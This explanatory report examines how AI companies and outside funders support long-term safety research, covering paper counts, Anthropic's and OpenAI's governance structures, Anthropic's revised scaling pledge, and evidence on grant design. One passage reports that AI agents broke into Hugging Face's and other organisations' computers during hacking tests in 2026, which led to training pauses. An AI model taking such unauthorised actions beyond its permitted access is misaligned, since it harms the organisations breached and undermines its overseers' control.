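*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini language model to help identify the papers about safety and reliability and sort them into eight subjects. They identified 1,178, of which 383 came from the companies and 795 from the universities.

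By these counts, about 15% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with about 12% of the universities'. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the dataset includes research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, the companies don't look less interested in safety than academics do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities.

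Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Work on bias declined, and Strauss and colleagues found that only academics still gave it attention. They also searched titles and abstracts for problems that appear once people use a product, such as misinformation, manipulation, and errors in medicine or finance. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with these problems.

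Researchers at AI companies wrote a lot about alignment, which many people consider the most distant problem of all, and little about harm to this year's customers. A simple theory of short-termism, in which companies neglect distant problems, would predict the opposite.

Part of the explanation is that "alignment" covers very different kinds of work. The dataset's definition includes learning from human or AI feedback and fine-tuning, which is further training to adjust a finished model's behaviour. Alignment can therefore mean a three-month project to make a chatbot follow instructions better, which can help sell the product, or a ten-year attempt to prove that debate is safe. Sorting papers by research horizon would answer the question better, but readers can rarely tell from a title and abstract how long the work took or what it will lead to.

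Companies also have reasons to avoid publishing studies of their products in use. If OpenAI found that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice to one user in a thousand, publishing the result would help doctors and regulators, but it would also help lawyers suing OpenAI. The company might fix the problem without publishing anything, and a count of its papers would then be the same as if it had done no research. Paper counts also don't measure what research cost. A project using thousands of chips counts the same as a short essay, and companies mostly keep their safety budgets private.

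The missing work overlaps with the long-term studies of people that governance researchers need, which depend on companies' records of how people used AI. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give outsiders structured access to such data, perhaps with some protection from lawsuits in return. Their project campaigns for more disclosure, so they had a reason to look for this gap. But the low figure for universities supports their argument, since academics have no product to protect and still published little on these subjects, probably in part because they can't see the data.

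### Long-term work that companies kept

Some groups doing slow research inside AI companies have lasted through many quarterly reports and several generations of models. Anthropic has funded interpretability since its founding in 2021, including the period when superposition held the work back. Google DeepMind has published technical safety research since 2016. In August 2024, the leaders of its AGI safety team wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. They didn't say how much compute the team had, and a larger team may still do shorter projects.

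Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also scaled back work for a good reason. In March 2025 they announced that they would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, the tool researchers had used to find millions of features in Claude. They had tested whether it could help detect harmful requests, and a simpler, older method worked better. The team published its negative results and moved to other approaches, as a funder should want from researchers halfway through a ten-year programme. Someone counting cancelled projects might still record this as another retreat from long-term research.

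The events of summer 2026 show that companies will sometimes accept an immediate setback for safety. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run of that type until 28 August. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. It stopped outside hacking tests and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks, it said in a post on 31 August.

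Both companies were competing for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public, so even a two-week delay could have hurt them. That they paused anyway suggests managers do not sacrifice everything to the next release. However, both pauses followed accidents, and the companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent another one. Repairs of this kind take weeks and produce a visible result. A seven-year programme also needs compute in quarters when nothing has gone wrong and customers are waiting for the same chips.

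## Can a company's legal structure protect research from investors?

Suppose an AI company promises a safety team $100 million a year for seven years. In the third year, its managers want to halve the budget and use the team's chips to serve customers. Whether they succeed depends partly on the company's legal structure, which determines who can make the cut, who can stop it, and whether anyone can go to court over it.

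In an ordinary American company, managers can cut research on their own authority. The board of directors can stop them, because it hires and fires the chief executive. But shareholders elect the board and can replace directors who protect research that shareholders don't want. The researchers have no vote and usually no right to sue. Several AI companies have changed parts of this arrangement.

### A duty to balance interests

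The mildest change is to become a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Delaware law requires directors of these companies to balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, describes a July 2026 Delaware ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, under which directors of an ordinary company must pursue only shareholders' wealth, while directors of a public benefit corporation must balance it with other interests. Directors of an ordinary company can still approve a seven-year programme if they expect it to increase shareholders' wealth eventually. The difference matters more for research that mostly benefits the public.

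A company's legal structure also matters in a takeover. In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report, Gadinis cites Elon Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could turn down a similar offer from a buyer who planned to close a laboratory doing long-term research.

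But directors can weigh all these interests, halve the programme and still obey the law. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form permits directors to consider the public without making them directly accountable to it. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to weigh these interests, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. Even then, a court will accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person could have made it. A shareholder who sued Anthropic for spending too little or too much on safety research would therefore probably lose.

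A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported a year later.

### Votes that investors can't outnumber

Founders who want more protection can keep a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg does this at Meta with shares that carry ten votes each. Anthropic's founders use a single special share. The company's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), describes this share and sets out five classes of stock.

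| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors, with a limit on one seat | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
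| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders own roughly 9% of Anthropic, judging by the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which include some stock options and similar rights. Their Class F share still gives them a majority of the votes on general matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out that each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of the seven can decide. The founders could therefore outvote all other shareholders if those shareholders tried to remove the founders' allies from the board for spending too much on research.

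Founders who hold a majority of votes can still find it harder to raise money and pay staff when the share price falls. Their control also doesn't protect researchers if the founders themselves want to cut the research. Zuckerberg had full control of Meta when it turned away from the slow research at FAIR.

Investors readily accepted Anthropic's terms, and the shares rose by more than a third on their first day of trading. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that the company had warned investors its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, even their long-term ones. According to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, took many calls from investment managers before the listing, but few asked about governance.

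Glenn Davis, who runs the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, is less comfortable with the arrangement. He told the same reporters that the founders are ultimately "accountable to themselves". The successful listing shows that investors will give up control of a fast-growing company, but not how they would react if the founders used that control to do something expensive.

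### Who chooses Anthropic's directors?

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose much of its board. The trust's five trustees, including former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, own no Anthropic stock.

According to the prospectus's cover page, the trust has general authority to elect and remove most of the directors, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't count in those elections. But the trust fully controls only three seats. The prospectus therefore doesn't fully support either the press accounts that say the trust controls a majority of the board or the Los Angeles Times's description of the founders' control as "impregnable" by design.

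The board has seven seats. As Ortutay explains from the filing, the trust elects three directors, and the other shareholders elect three more, which in practice means that the founders do. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Anthropic can put its president, Daniela Amodei, on this committee because of an exemption in Nasdaq's rules, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

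In the example of the seven-year programme, the chief executive could halve the budget without asking the trust, which has no say in daily management. If the trust's three directors objected and forced a vote, and the founders' three supported the cut, the seventh director would decide. If that director sided with the founders, the trust couldn't remove him or her on its own. Replacing its own three directors wouldn't help, since they already opposed the cut.

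NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly either and would need four directors willing to do it. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told DT Next that the changes before the listing "watered down" the trust's authority, although he didn't think they fundamentally altered how Anthropic is run.

Under the 2026 terms, the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees support them, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the full prospectus. They would presumably get that support through Class E, the employees' special stock. In the trust's original form, a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from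 that period, argued that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

Moving the override from investors to insiders makes it harder for impatient shareholders to remove the trust. But many employees own ordinary shares as well as their special stock, which has no financial value, so a decision that costs Anthropic money also costs them money. They could side with the founders against the trust for the same reasons an outside investor would.

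The founders' majority ends about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times. The board then splits into three groups, with one elected each year, a common takeover defence because nobody can replace the whole board in a single vote. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. He describes it as a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and trustees with that focus might treat a quiet seven-year programme like any other cost.

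### Why legal control wasn't enough at OpenAI

OpenAI's legal structure in 2023 looked stronger than Anthropic's does now. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. When they fired Sam Altman that November, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Investors also applied pressure, and most of the directors who removed Altman left after he returned, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

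Investors and employees had no legal power to reverse the directors' decision, but they could do so in practice because OpenAI couldn't operate without staff and money, and many of the staff owned valuable shares.

After OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. That may have reassured investors, but if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't remove the chief executive, it is also less able to overrule him about research, which should worry anyone relying on the trust.

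During the same period, OpenAI failed to keep its promise to spend a fifth of its compute on its Superalignment team's work, and spent much less. Because a nonprofit controlled the company, shareholders could not have stopped it from spending that much on a distant problem, but nobody could force it to keep the promise either.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove all the directors, which is more than Anthropic's trust can do. Before the change, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. It promised them that its directors would consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions, and that a committee of the Foundation could stop the release of a model.

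These promises give OpenAI an outside enforcer that Anthropic lacks, since an attorney general can go to court without owning any shares. The promises could help stop a dangerous release, but they set no minimum research budget, so they don't guarantee funding for seven years of research. Almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so in most disputes they would have had to overrule decisions they had made as company directors.

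Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object to both companies' structures from the investors' perspective, because each company raises billions from people who want a profit, then lets a self-appointed group decide how much of that profit to give up. They compare this with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Several American states responded by selling Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in total, and Unilever couldn't easily remove the board.

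The power that Fried and Reiter see as a risk also lets a company fund research its investors wouldn't pay for. The objection still matters to researchers, because investors may provide less money, or charge more for it, if they expect it to serve other people's aims. Directors whom investors can't remove can also keep funding a failing project for years.

### DeepMind's attempt to gain autonomy

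Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, similar to those that nonprofits use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google refused. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks had ended, the Wall Street Journal reported the following month.

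DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google already owned it and had been covering its large losses, which few other funders could have afforded to do. In 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and gave the combined laboratory more responsibility for products. Anthropic's founders had more bargaining power because they could choose their company's legal structure before most of their investors arrived.

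DeepMind did some of its best long-term work without legal protection from its owner, Google. Its researchers started on AlphaFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in 2016 and had highly accurate results by 2020. They later gave away predictions for about 200 million proteins. Google could have stopped the work in any of those years. So a rich and patient owner can be enough, though the researchers had no guarantee that Google would stay patient.

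### Start-ups with nothing to sell

Another approach is to find investors who agree from the beginning to wait. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after he left OpenAI, raised $1 billion in 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025 without offering a product. The Economist counts 29 research start-ups of this kind. They have raised $23 billion, an average of about $790 million each, but only part of that money is for safety research.

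When founders control a company, they decide its research budget, and investors generally can't take back money they have already paid in. But investors can refuse to pay more, so the funding cycle is the time until the cash runs out. A company that has $3 billion and spends $500 million a year can work for six years before it needs more money from investors. If larger experiments raise its spending to $1.5 billion a year, the cash lasts only two years.

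A company without customers doesn't have to divide its chips between them and its researchers. But it has no revenue to fall back on if investors lose interest, and competitors can still hire away its staff. Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when that failed, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Later that year, co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in an interview that the company might change its plan to release nothing before it had built superintelligence. Investors who paid for years of uninterrupted research may therefore end up with an ordinary AI company, and the founders wouldn't necessarily have broken a legally enforceable promise.

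### The pledge Anthropic rewrote

A company can also write down in advance what it will do when safety becomes expensive. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the safeguards its models needed to their capabilities. If the models improved faster than the safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", according to a passage quoted in the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. A longtime critic quoted in the same post said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses was bound so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens.

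Anthropic's board could change the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no outsider had to agree. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. Semafor reported that if Anthropic lacked a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promised to pause when its safeguards were inadequate.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, argued that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop while competitors carried on. This is a serious argument, because a pause by the most careful developer could leave less careful ones in front. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to accept a disadvantage isn't worth much if the company can withdraw it when the disadvantage arrives. The pledge lasted 29 months, and throughout that time Anthropic was private and already had both its trust and its duty to balance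 interests. A seven-year research programme that depended on a similar promise would have lost its protection in the third year.

Anthropic has still voluntarily made some sacrifices for safety. Its founders told investors in the prospectus that holding back its most capable model until the safeguards were ready had lost it substantial revenue and ground to competitors. It also paused some of its riskier training in August 2026, six months after it dropped the pledge. The company can choose to put safety first, but nobody outside it could have required either decision.

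On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would keep investing in safety research, including alignment and interpretability, and would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said in a statement quoted by Hindustan Times. The promise goes further than the February policy and further than the prospectus, which Mowshowitz had read as ruling out a unilateral slowdown.

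The statement doesn't specify an amount of money or a period of years. Investors can sue a company that misleads them about facts, but American courts tend to dismiss claims based on broad statements of good intentions. Amodei and his co-founders have enough votes to keep the promise over investors' objections, or to abandon it. Gadinis similarly thinks that Anthropic's structure as a whole can protect the company's promise to be trustworthy but can't fulfil it.

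### What would make a research budget binding?

Special shares, trusts and foundations determine who makes decisions. They can stop investors from forcing a cut to the seven-year programme, but they don't oblige anyone to pay for it. That obligation requires a ring-fenced budget and someone other than the managers who can enforce the restriction.

A board resolution to spend $700 million over seven years would be the weakest commitment, because the same board could cancel it at its next meeting. A contract to pay a university $100 million a year would be stronger, because the university could sue if the company stopped paying. The strongest commitment would be to transfer the whole $700 million upfront to a separate trust with its own trustees. The money would then be safe even if the company went bankrupt, whereas a university with a contract would have to claim what it was owed alongside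 the other creditors.

Compute is harder to guarantee, because a fixed number of chips loses value as newer ones appear, and money may buy little if all the good chips are already taken. The agreement would need to promise either a share of whatever computing capacity the company has at the time or a certain amount of computing work each year, and an outside auditor would have to check that the researchers received it. The agreement should restrict the purpose of the money but leave the choice of method to the researchers. A agreement that fixed the method might have forced Google DeepMind's researchers to keep working on sparse autoencoders after their own tests had shown that a simpler tool was better.

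Law professors Fan and Nguyen, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, want the law to require AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Such a committee can ask why a programme lost its funding but can't restore the money unless it also controls a budget.

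Companies have good reasons to avoid binding themselves for seven years, since a research plan may turn out to be wrong or the company may need the money to survive. But AI companies already accept this risk when they buy compute. Anthropic can't simply cancel its ten-year commitment to Amazon if it finds a better use for the money, yet it hasn't given anyone a comparable claim on its safety budget.

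The closest public example is a partnership between Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture. Each plans to invest about $1 billion or more over five years to expand independent assessment of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, or roughly 26 hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Accenture might be able to enforce the arrangement if a signed contract specifies the amounts, but the money is for assessing AI systems, not for a long research programme. Anthropic has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, but that purpose is broad enough to include spending unrelated to research, such as building a hospital.

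No frontier developer has publicly made a commitment that an outsider could enforce to a multi-year budget for its own safety research. A company may have such an agreement privately, but it would have little reason to keep the agreement secret, since publicizing it would help recruit the researchers it was meant to protect.

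## Does longer and more secure funding produce better research?

A company that bound itself to fund a safety programme for seven years would give up the right to withdraw the money. That commitment is easier to justify if researchers do better work when their funding is secure. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) gives the main theoretical reason to think they do.

Suppose a researcher picks a method each year. A familiar method succeeds half the time. A new method either always works or never works, and the chance that it works is 40%. In a one-year job, the familiar method is better. Over two years, it is better to start with the new method and go back to the familiar one if it fails. The researcher can then expect 0.4 successes in the first year and 0.7 in the second, or 1.1 in total, compared with 1.0 from using the familiar method twice. Over ten years, the totals are 6.7 and 5. Trying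 the new method shows whether it works, which is more useful to someone who has longer to use that information.

A funder often can't see which method a researcher is using. If the funder pays for success in the first year, the researcher will choose the familiar method. If the pay is the same whatever happens, the researcher has little reason to work hard. In Manso's model, the cheapest way to encourage exploration is to pay nothing extra for early success, tolerate early failure and pay well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. For very risky work, the best contract may even pay for early failure, because failing is then good evidence that the researcher tried something new.

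The funder also has to commit in advance. A series of one-year contracts is good enough for routine work, but it makes exploration more expensive and sometimes impossible, because each contract can reward only that year's results. Managers at OpenAI reassessed the Superalignment team's compute every quarter, so the team worked under something close to a series of three-month contracts.

Under the theory, researchers need prompt feedback so that they can drop a new method that isn't working, which is a reason not to leave them alone for seven years. The threat of losing their funding can discourage idleness, but it also makes the familiar method more attractive. Which effect is stronger depends on the work.

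### An experiment with a lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested the theory on 379 people in a Harvard laboratory. Each person ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's price, colour, and sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager recommended selling sour green lemonade at a high price in the business district. This made a decent profit, but selling cheap, sweet, pink lemonade near the school made more. Anyone who moved to the school but kept the old recipe did worse at first, so finding the best strategy usually meant earning less for some rounds.

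The researchers paid people in five different ways.

| What people were paid | Share selling at the school in the last round |
|---|---|
| A fixed wage for each round | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | Just over 80% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds, but the game ended early if profits in the first ten were too low | 45% |
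| As in the row above, with compensation if the game ended early | 65% |

The last two figures leave out people whose game ended early.

Security helped less when people had nothing to gain from using it well. People paid only for later profits did best. Those on a fixed wage could also experiment without losing money, but they spent less time on each decision (24 seconds on average, compared with 31) and kept worse records.

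The threat of early termination removed most of the advantage. In the first ten rounds, people who faced it tried somewhere other than the business district 47% of the time, compared with 82% for people with the same pay and no threat. But those under threat could avoid termination by following the previous manager's advice, so they had a reason to be cautious. A review based on what people had learned might have had a different effect.

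The experiment was a one-hour game in which people earned about $24, so its results may not apply to seven years of laboratory research. The researchers also knew that a better strategy existed, whereas a team looking for a way to rule out hidden aims in a model may be looking for a method that doesn't exist. Huang (2025) registered a repeat of the experiment in China and the United States as *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, and it was still under way in March 2026.

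### Scientists with secure money

The best evidence from real research comes from American biology and medicine. In the 1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, appointed scientists for five years at a time and let them choose their own projects. The first review was lenient, and scientists who failed a review got reduced support while they wound down their work. Most of their colleagues relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project and was hard to renew without results.

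Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Because the institute chooses people who are already doing well, they used each scientist's earlier record to estimate the chance of being appointed, and gave more weight to prize winners who had looked like strong candidates. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that a lasting difference in ability would not affect the result.

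The institute's scientists published about 39% more papers than the comparison group would suggest, and nearly twice as many papers in the most cited 1%. They also moved further from their earlier subjects and had about 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment, after allowing for the papers' age.

Azoulay and colleagues saw the flops as a sign that scientists were taking more risks. This is plausible, but flops grew by about as much as total output, so the share of papers that flopped barely changed. The growth in highly cited papers is more impressive because it was much faster than the growth in total output.

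Longer funding may not have caused the better research. The institute also gave its scientists more money and more freedom to spend it. Its selectors may have used interviews and unpublished results to identify people who were about to do excellent work. Statistical matching can't correct for that information, because it doesn't appear in a publication record and the study's researchers couldn't see it.

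Prestige is a less likely explanation. In 2014, Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang examined papers that the institute's scientists had published before their appointments. If the institute's name attracted citations, those older papers should have gained citations after the appointments too. They gained only a few, and the effect was short-lived.

The Howard Hughes study is therefore good evidence for a package of long terms, lenient early reviews, freedom, generous funding and careful selection. It doesn't show what would happen if a funder extended an ordinary three-year grant to seven years and changed nothing else.

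In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) described a hypothetical grant, with its size and length chosen at random, to each of a group of professors at major American research universities and asked how it would change their research. Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but made only those with tenure, a permanent job that a university can rarely end, more willing to take risks. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% changed the share of professors choosing a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points.

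The professors also valued extra money much more than extra time. On average they would give up only about $50,000 to make a grant last a year longer, though the median grant at their universities was worth $300,000 over three years. Some presumably expected to win another grant when the first ran out. People may also be bad at predicting how they would use hypothetical funding.

Even with a five-year grant, a risky project can hurt the career of a researcher without tenure, who will need a new job in year six and may have only a failed project to show for the time. Many AI safety researchers work at companies or small nonprofits and have no tenure. An AI safety programme might encourage more ambitious work by promising to keep them on after an honest failure than by giving them an extra year of funding.

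Gaps between grants also do lasting damage. Wei Yang Tham and colleagues studied staff in laboratories that depended on one main NIH grant. When the grant's renewal came more than 30 days late, staff became about 40% more likely to have no job in the United States, a rise of three percentage points. Many appeared to leave the country, and they rarely published again. Funders can avoid much of this at little cost by deciding on renewals well before the money runs out.

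### Bell Labs, CERN and fixed-term programmes

Advocates of long-term research funding often cite famous institutions. The histories of these institutions are weaker evidence than the studies of individual scientists, because there are no identical institutions with less secure funding to compare them with. The histories are still useful for seeing how an institution can fund decades of work and stop projects that aren't making progress.

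| Institution | Source of money | Term | How failed work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs | Telephone customers, through a regulated monopoly | None fixed | Managers move staff to other projects |
| CERN | Member states, under a treaty | None fixed | The laboratory's leaders and member states close or replace large machines |
| ARPA-type agencies | A government, usually through annual budgets | Often three to five years per programme | A programme manager stops a project, or the programme expires |
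| Focused research organisations | Mainly philanthropists | About five to seven years | The organisation closes or hands over its work |

Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system until the government broke it up in 1984. Bell Labs researchers invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication there a year later. AT&T could fund research patiently because it could recover much of the cost through telephone charges. The appropriability problem was also smaller for AT&T, which captured many of the benefits of the research because any improvement to the network improved its own business.

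Bell Labs could also abandon work it had pursued for decades. Its engineers spent much of the mid-twentieth century developing the waveguide, a hollow metal pipe that carried telephone calls as high-frequency radio waves. They tested it successfully in New Jersey in the 1970s, but dropped it because optical fibre would be cheaper. Others at Bell Labs were already working on fibre, so the lab could keep pursuing the same goal without dismissing everyone who had worked on the waveguide.

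Several European countries also had telephone monopolies with their own laboratories, but none produced a list of discoveries comparable to Bell Labs', so secure money can't fully explain its success. Copying Bell Labs would also mean giving an AI company a monopoly, which could cause other harms, and trusting it to spend the profits on research.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows how governments can share the cost of a project too large for one of them. Physicists began planning its Large Hadron Collider in 1984, and the member states approved it in 1994. It first ran in 2008, and in 2012 physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, the particle they most wanted to find. The United States tried to build an even larger machine in Texas but paid for it through annual votes in Congress, which cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Annual votes weren't the only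 problem, because the estimated cost had also risen sharply and few other countries had helped to pay.

Funding set by treaty can still be cut. CERN's members reduced their contributions in 1996 under pressure from Germany, and the laboratory had to borrow money to finish the Large Hadron Collider. But a member that wants to stop paying altogether has to leave the organisation, which is more visible than reducing an item in a national budget.

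CERN has been willing to stop work that might have been close to success. In 2000 it closed its previous collider to make room for a new one, although physicists had seen possible signs of the Higgs boson and some wanted to keep the collider running for another year. The particle later turned out to be too heavy for the old machine to produce. CERN's leaders couldn't have known this, but they had a better machine planned and a clear question to answer with it. AI safety researchers rarely have such a clear plan or question. For example, nobody studying neural networks in 2014 could have written a 28-year plan that included sparse autoencoders.

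ARPA-type agencies do almost the opposite. They take their name from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Defense Department created in 1958 and now calls DARPA. It hires experts for a few years, gives each one a budget, and lets them choose projects and end those that disappoint. The agency funded the ARPANET, which developed into the internet.

DARPA's work on speech recognition shows that a short programme can achieve its goal and still end before the technology is useful. In 1971 the agency started a five-year programme to build computers that could understand about 1,000 spoken words. A system at Carnegie Mellon University reached that target in 1976, but it was slow and could handle only a narrow range of sentences, and the agency didn't pay for a second stage. It didn't return to the subject on a large scale until 1984. IBM kept working on speech in the meantime and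 helped develop the statistical methods that later dominated the field.

Anna Goldstein and colleagues (2020) studied ARPA-E, a newer American agency that applies the model to energy. They compared 25 start-ups that it funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and other clean-energy companies. The funded start-ups patented more than every comparison group. They also did better commercially than the rejected applicants, but no better than the other clean-energy companies. This suggests that the agency helped inventors or chose them well, but it is little evidence that short terms were responsible.

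Focused research organisations are newer still. Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques proposed them in 2020 for work too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. Each has a full-time team, a planned end date and one goal, such as a new tool for mapping the brain. The team gets several years of secure funding without the funder committing to a permanent institution. The first ones started around the end of 2021, so there isn't yet a meaningful record of what happens when their terms end.

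### The case for stopping early

Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf point out that a funder who promises to tolerate failure may refuse to start the riskiest projects. Suppose a project costs $10 million in the first year and $90 million after that, and has a 10% chance of producing benefits worth $400 million. A funder who must commit the full $100 million can expect only $40 million in benefits, so the project isn't worth starting. But if the funder can learn in the first year whether the idea works, and stop if it doesn't, the expected cost falls to $19 million, which is less than the expected benefits.

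Even an imperfect review could be worth having. If it caught every bad idea but also rejected half the good ones, the project's expected benefits would be $20 million and its expected cost $14.5 million. However, society would lose half the breakthroughs. The calculation also assumes that a year of work produces evidence reviewers can judge. A theorist working on whether debate is safe may have nothing by then that distinguishes a good approach from a hopeless one, so reviewers would mostly be judging how well the theorist writes reports.

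Secure researchers can also become less productive. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) examined American academics before and after they got tenure. Afterwards, they generally published fewer papers that ranked in the most cited 5% of their field, and a smaller share of their papers reached that level. Their work also tended to become more novel, so some of the decline may come from taking more risks. Output held up better in laboratory sciences such as biology than in subjects such as mathematics, possibly because tenured biologists still have to win grants to run a laboratory. Alignment theorists need much less equipment, so they could face less outside scrutiny once their salaries were secure.

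Whole programmes can also keep to one approach for too long. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for AI. It cost about $400 million and relied on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. The engineers built working prototypes of machines specially designed for this, but by 1992 ordinary computers had become fast and cheap, and hardly anyone wanted the special ones. The project had planned stages, but it kept the same basic approach throughout.

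### Designing a seven-year programme

The evidence best supports a programme that judges researchers mainly on what they achieve over several years and doesn't punish them for early failure. The theory, the laboratory experiment and the Howard Hughes study all support this approach, but Manso worked on all three, so independent confirmation would be valuable. There is also good evidence for renewing funding before it lapses, and some laboratory evidence for compensating people whose projects end. Paying a team of ten a year's salary at $300,000 each would cost $3 million, less than half a percent of the budget of a programme that spends $100 million a year for seven years.

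At a first review in year three, reviewers could ask what the team has learned, whether its assumptions still hold and what would persuade it to stop. They should also be able to change the method without closing the whole programme. This approach follows from the theory and from the waveguide and Fifth Generation stories, but nobody seems to have tested it against counting results.

The case for simply making grants longer is weaker, especially for researchers without permanent jobs. The evidence for funding research through a monopoly or a treaty, or for setting a fixed closing date, is almost entirely anecdotal. A treaty makes most sense when researchers need shared equipment that will take decades to build and use. For most safety research, a funder would do better to copy the Howard Hughes terms and keep enough money in reserve to continue the projects that pass their reviews.

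## Who funds long programmes outside the companies, and for how long?

Outside the AI companies, the largest funder of technical safety research is probably Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

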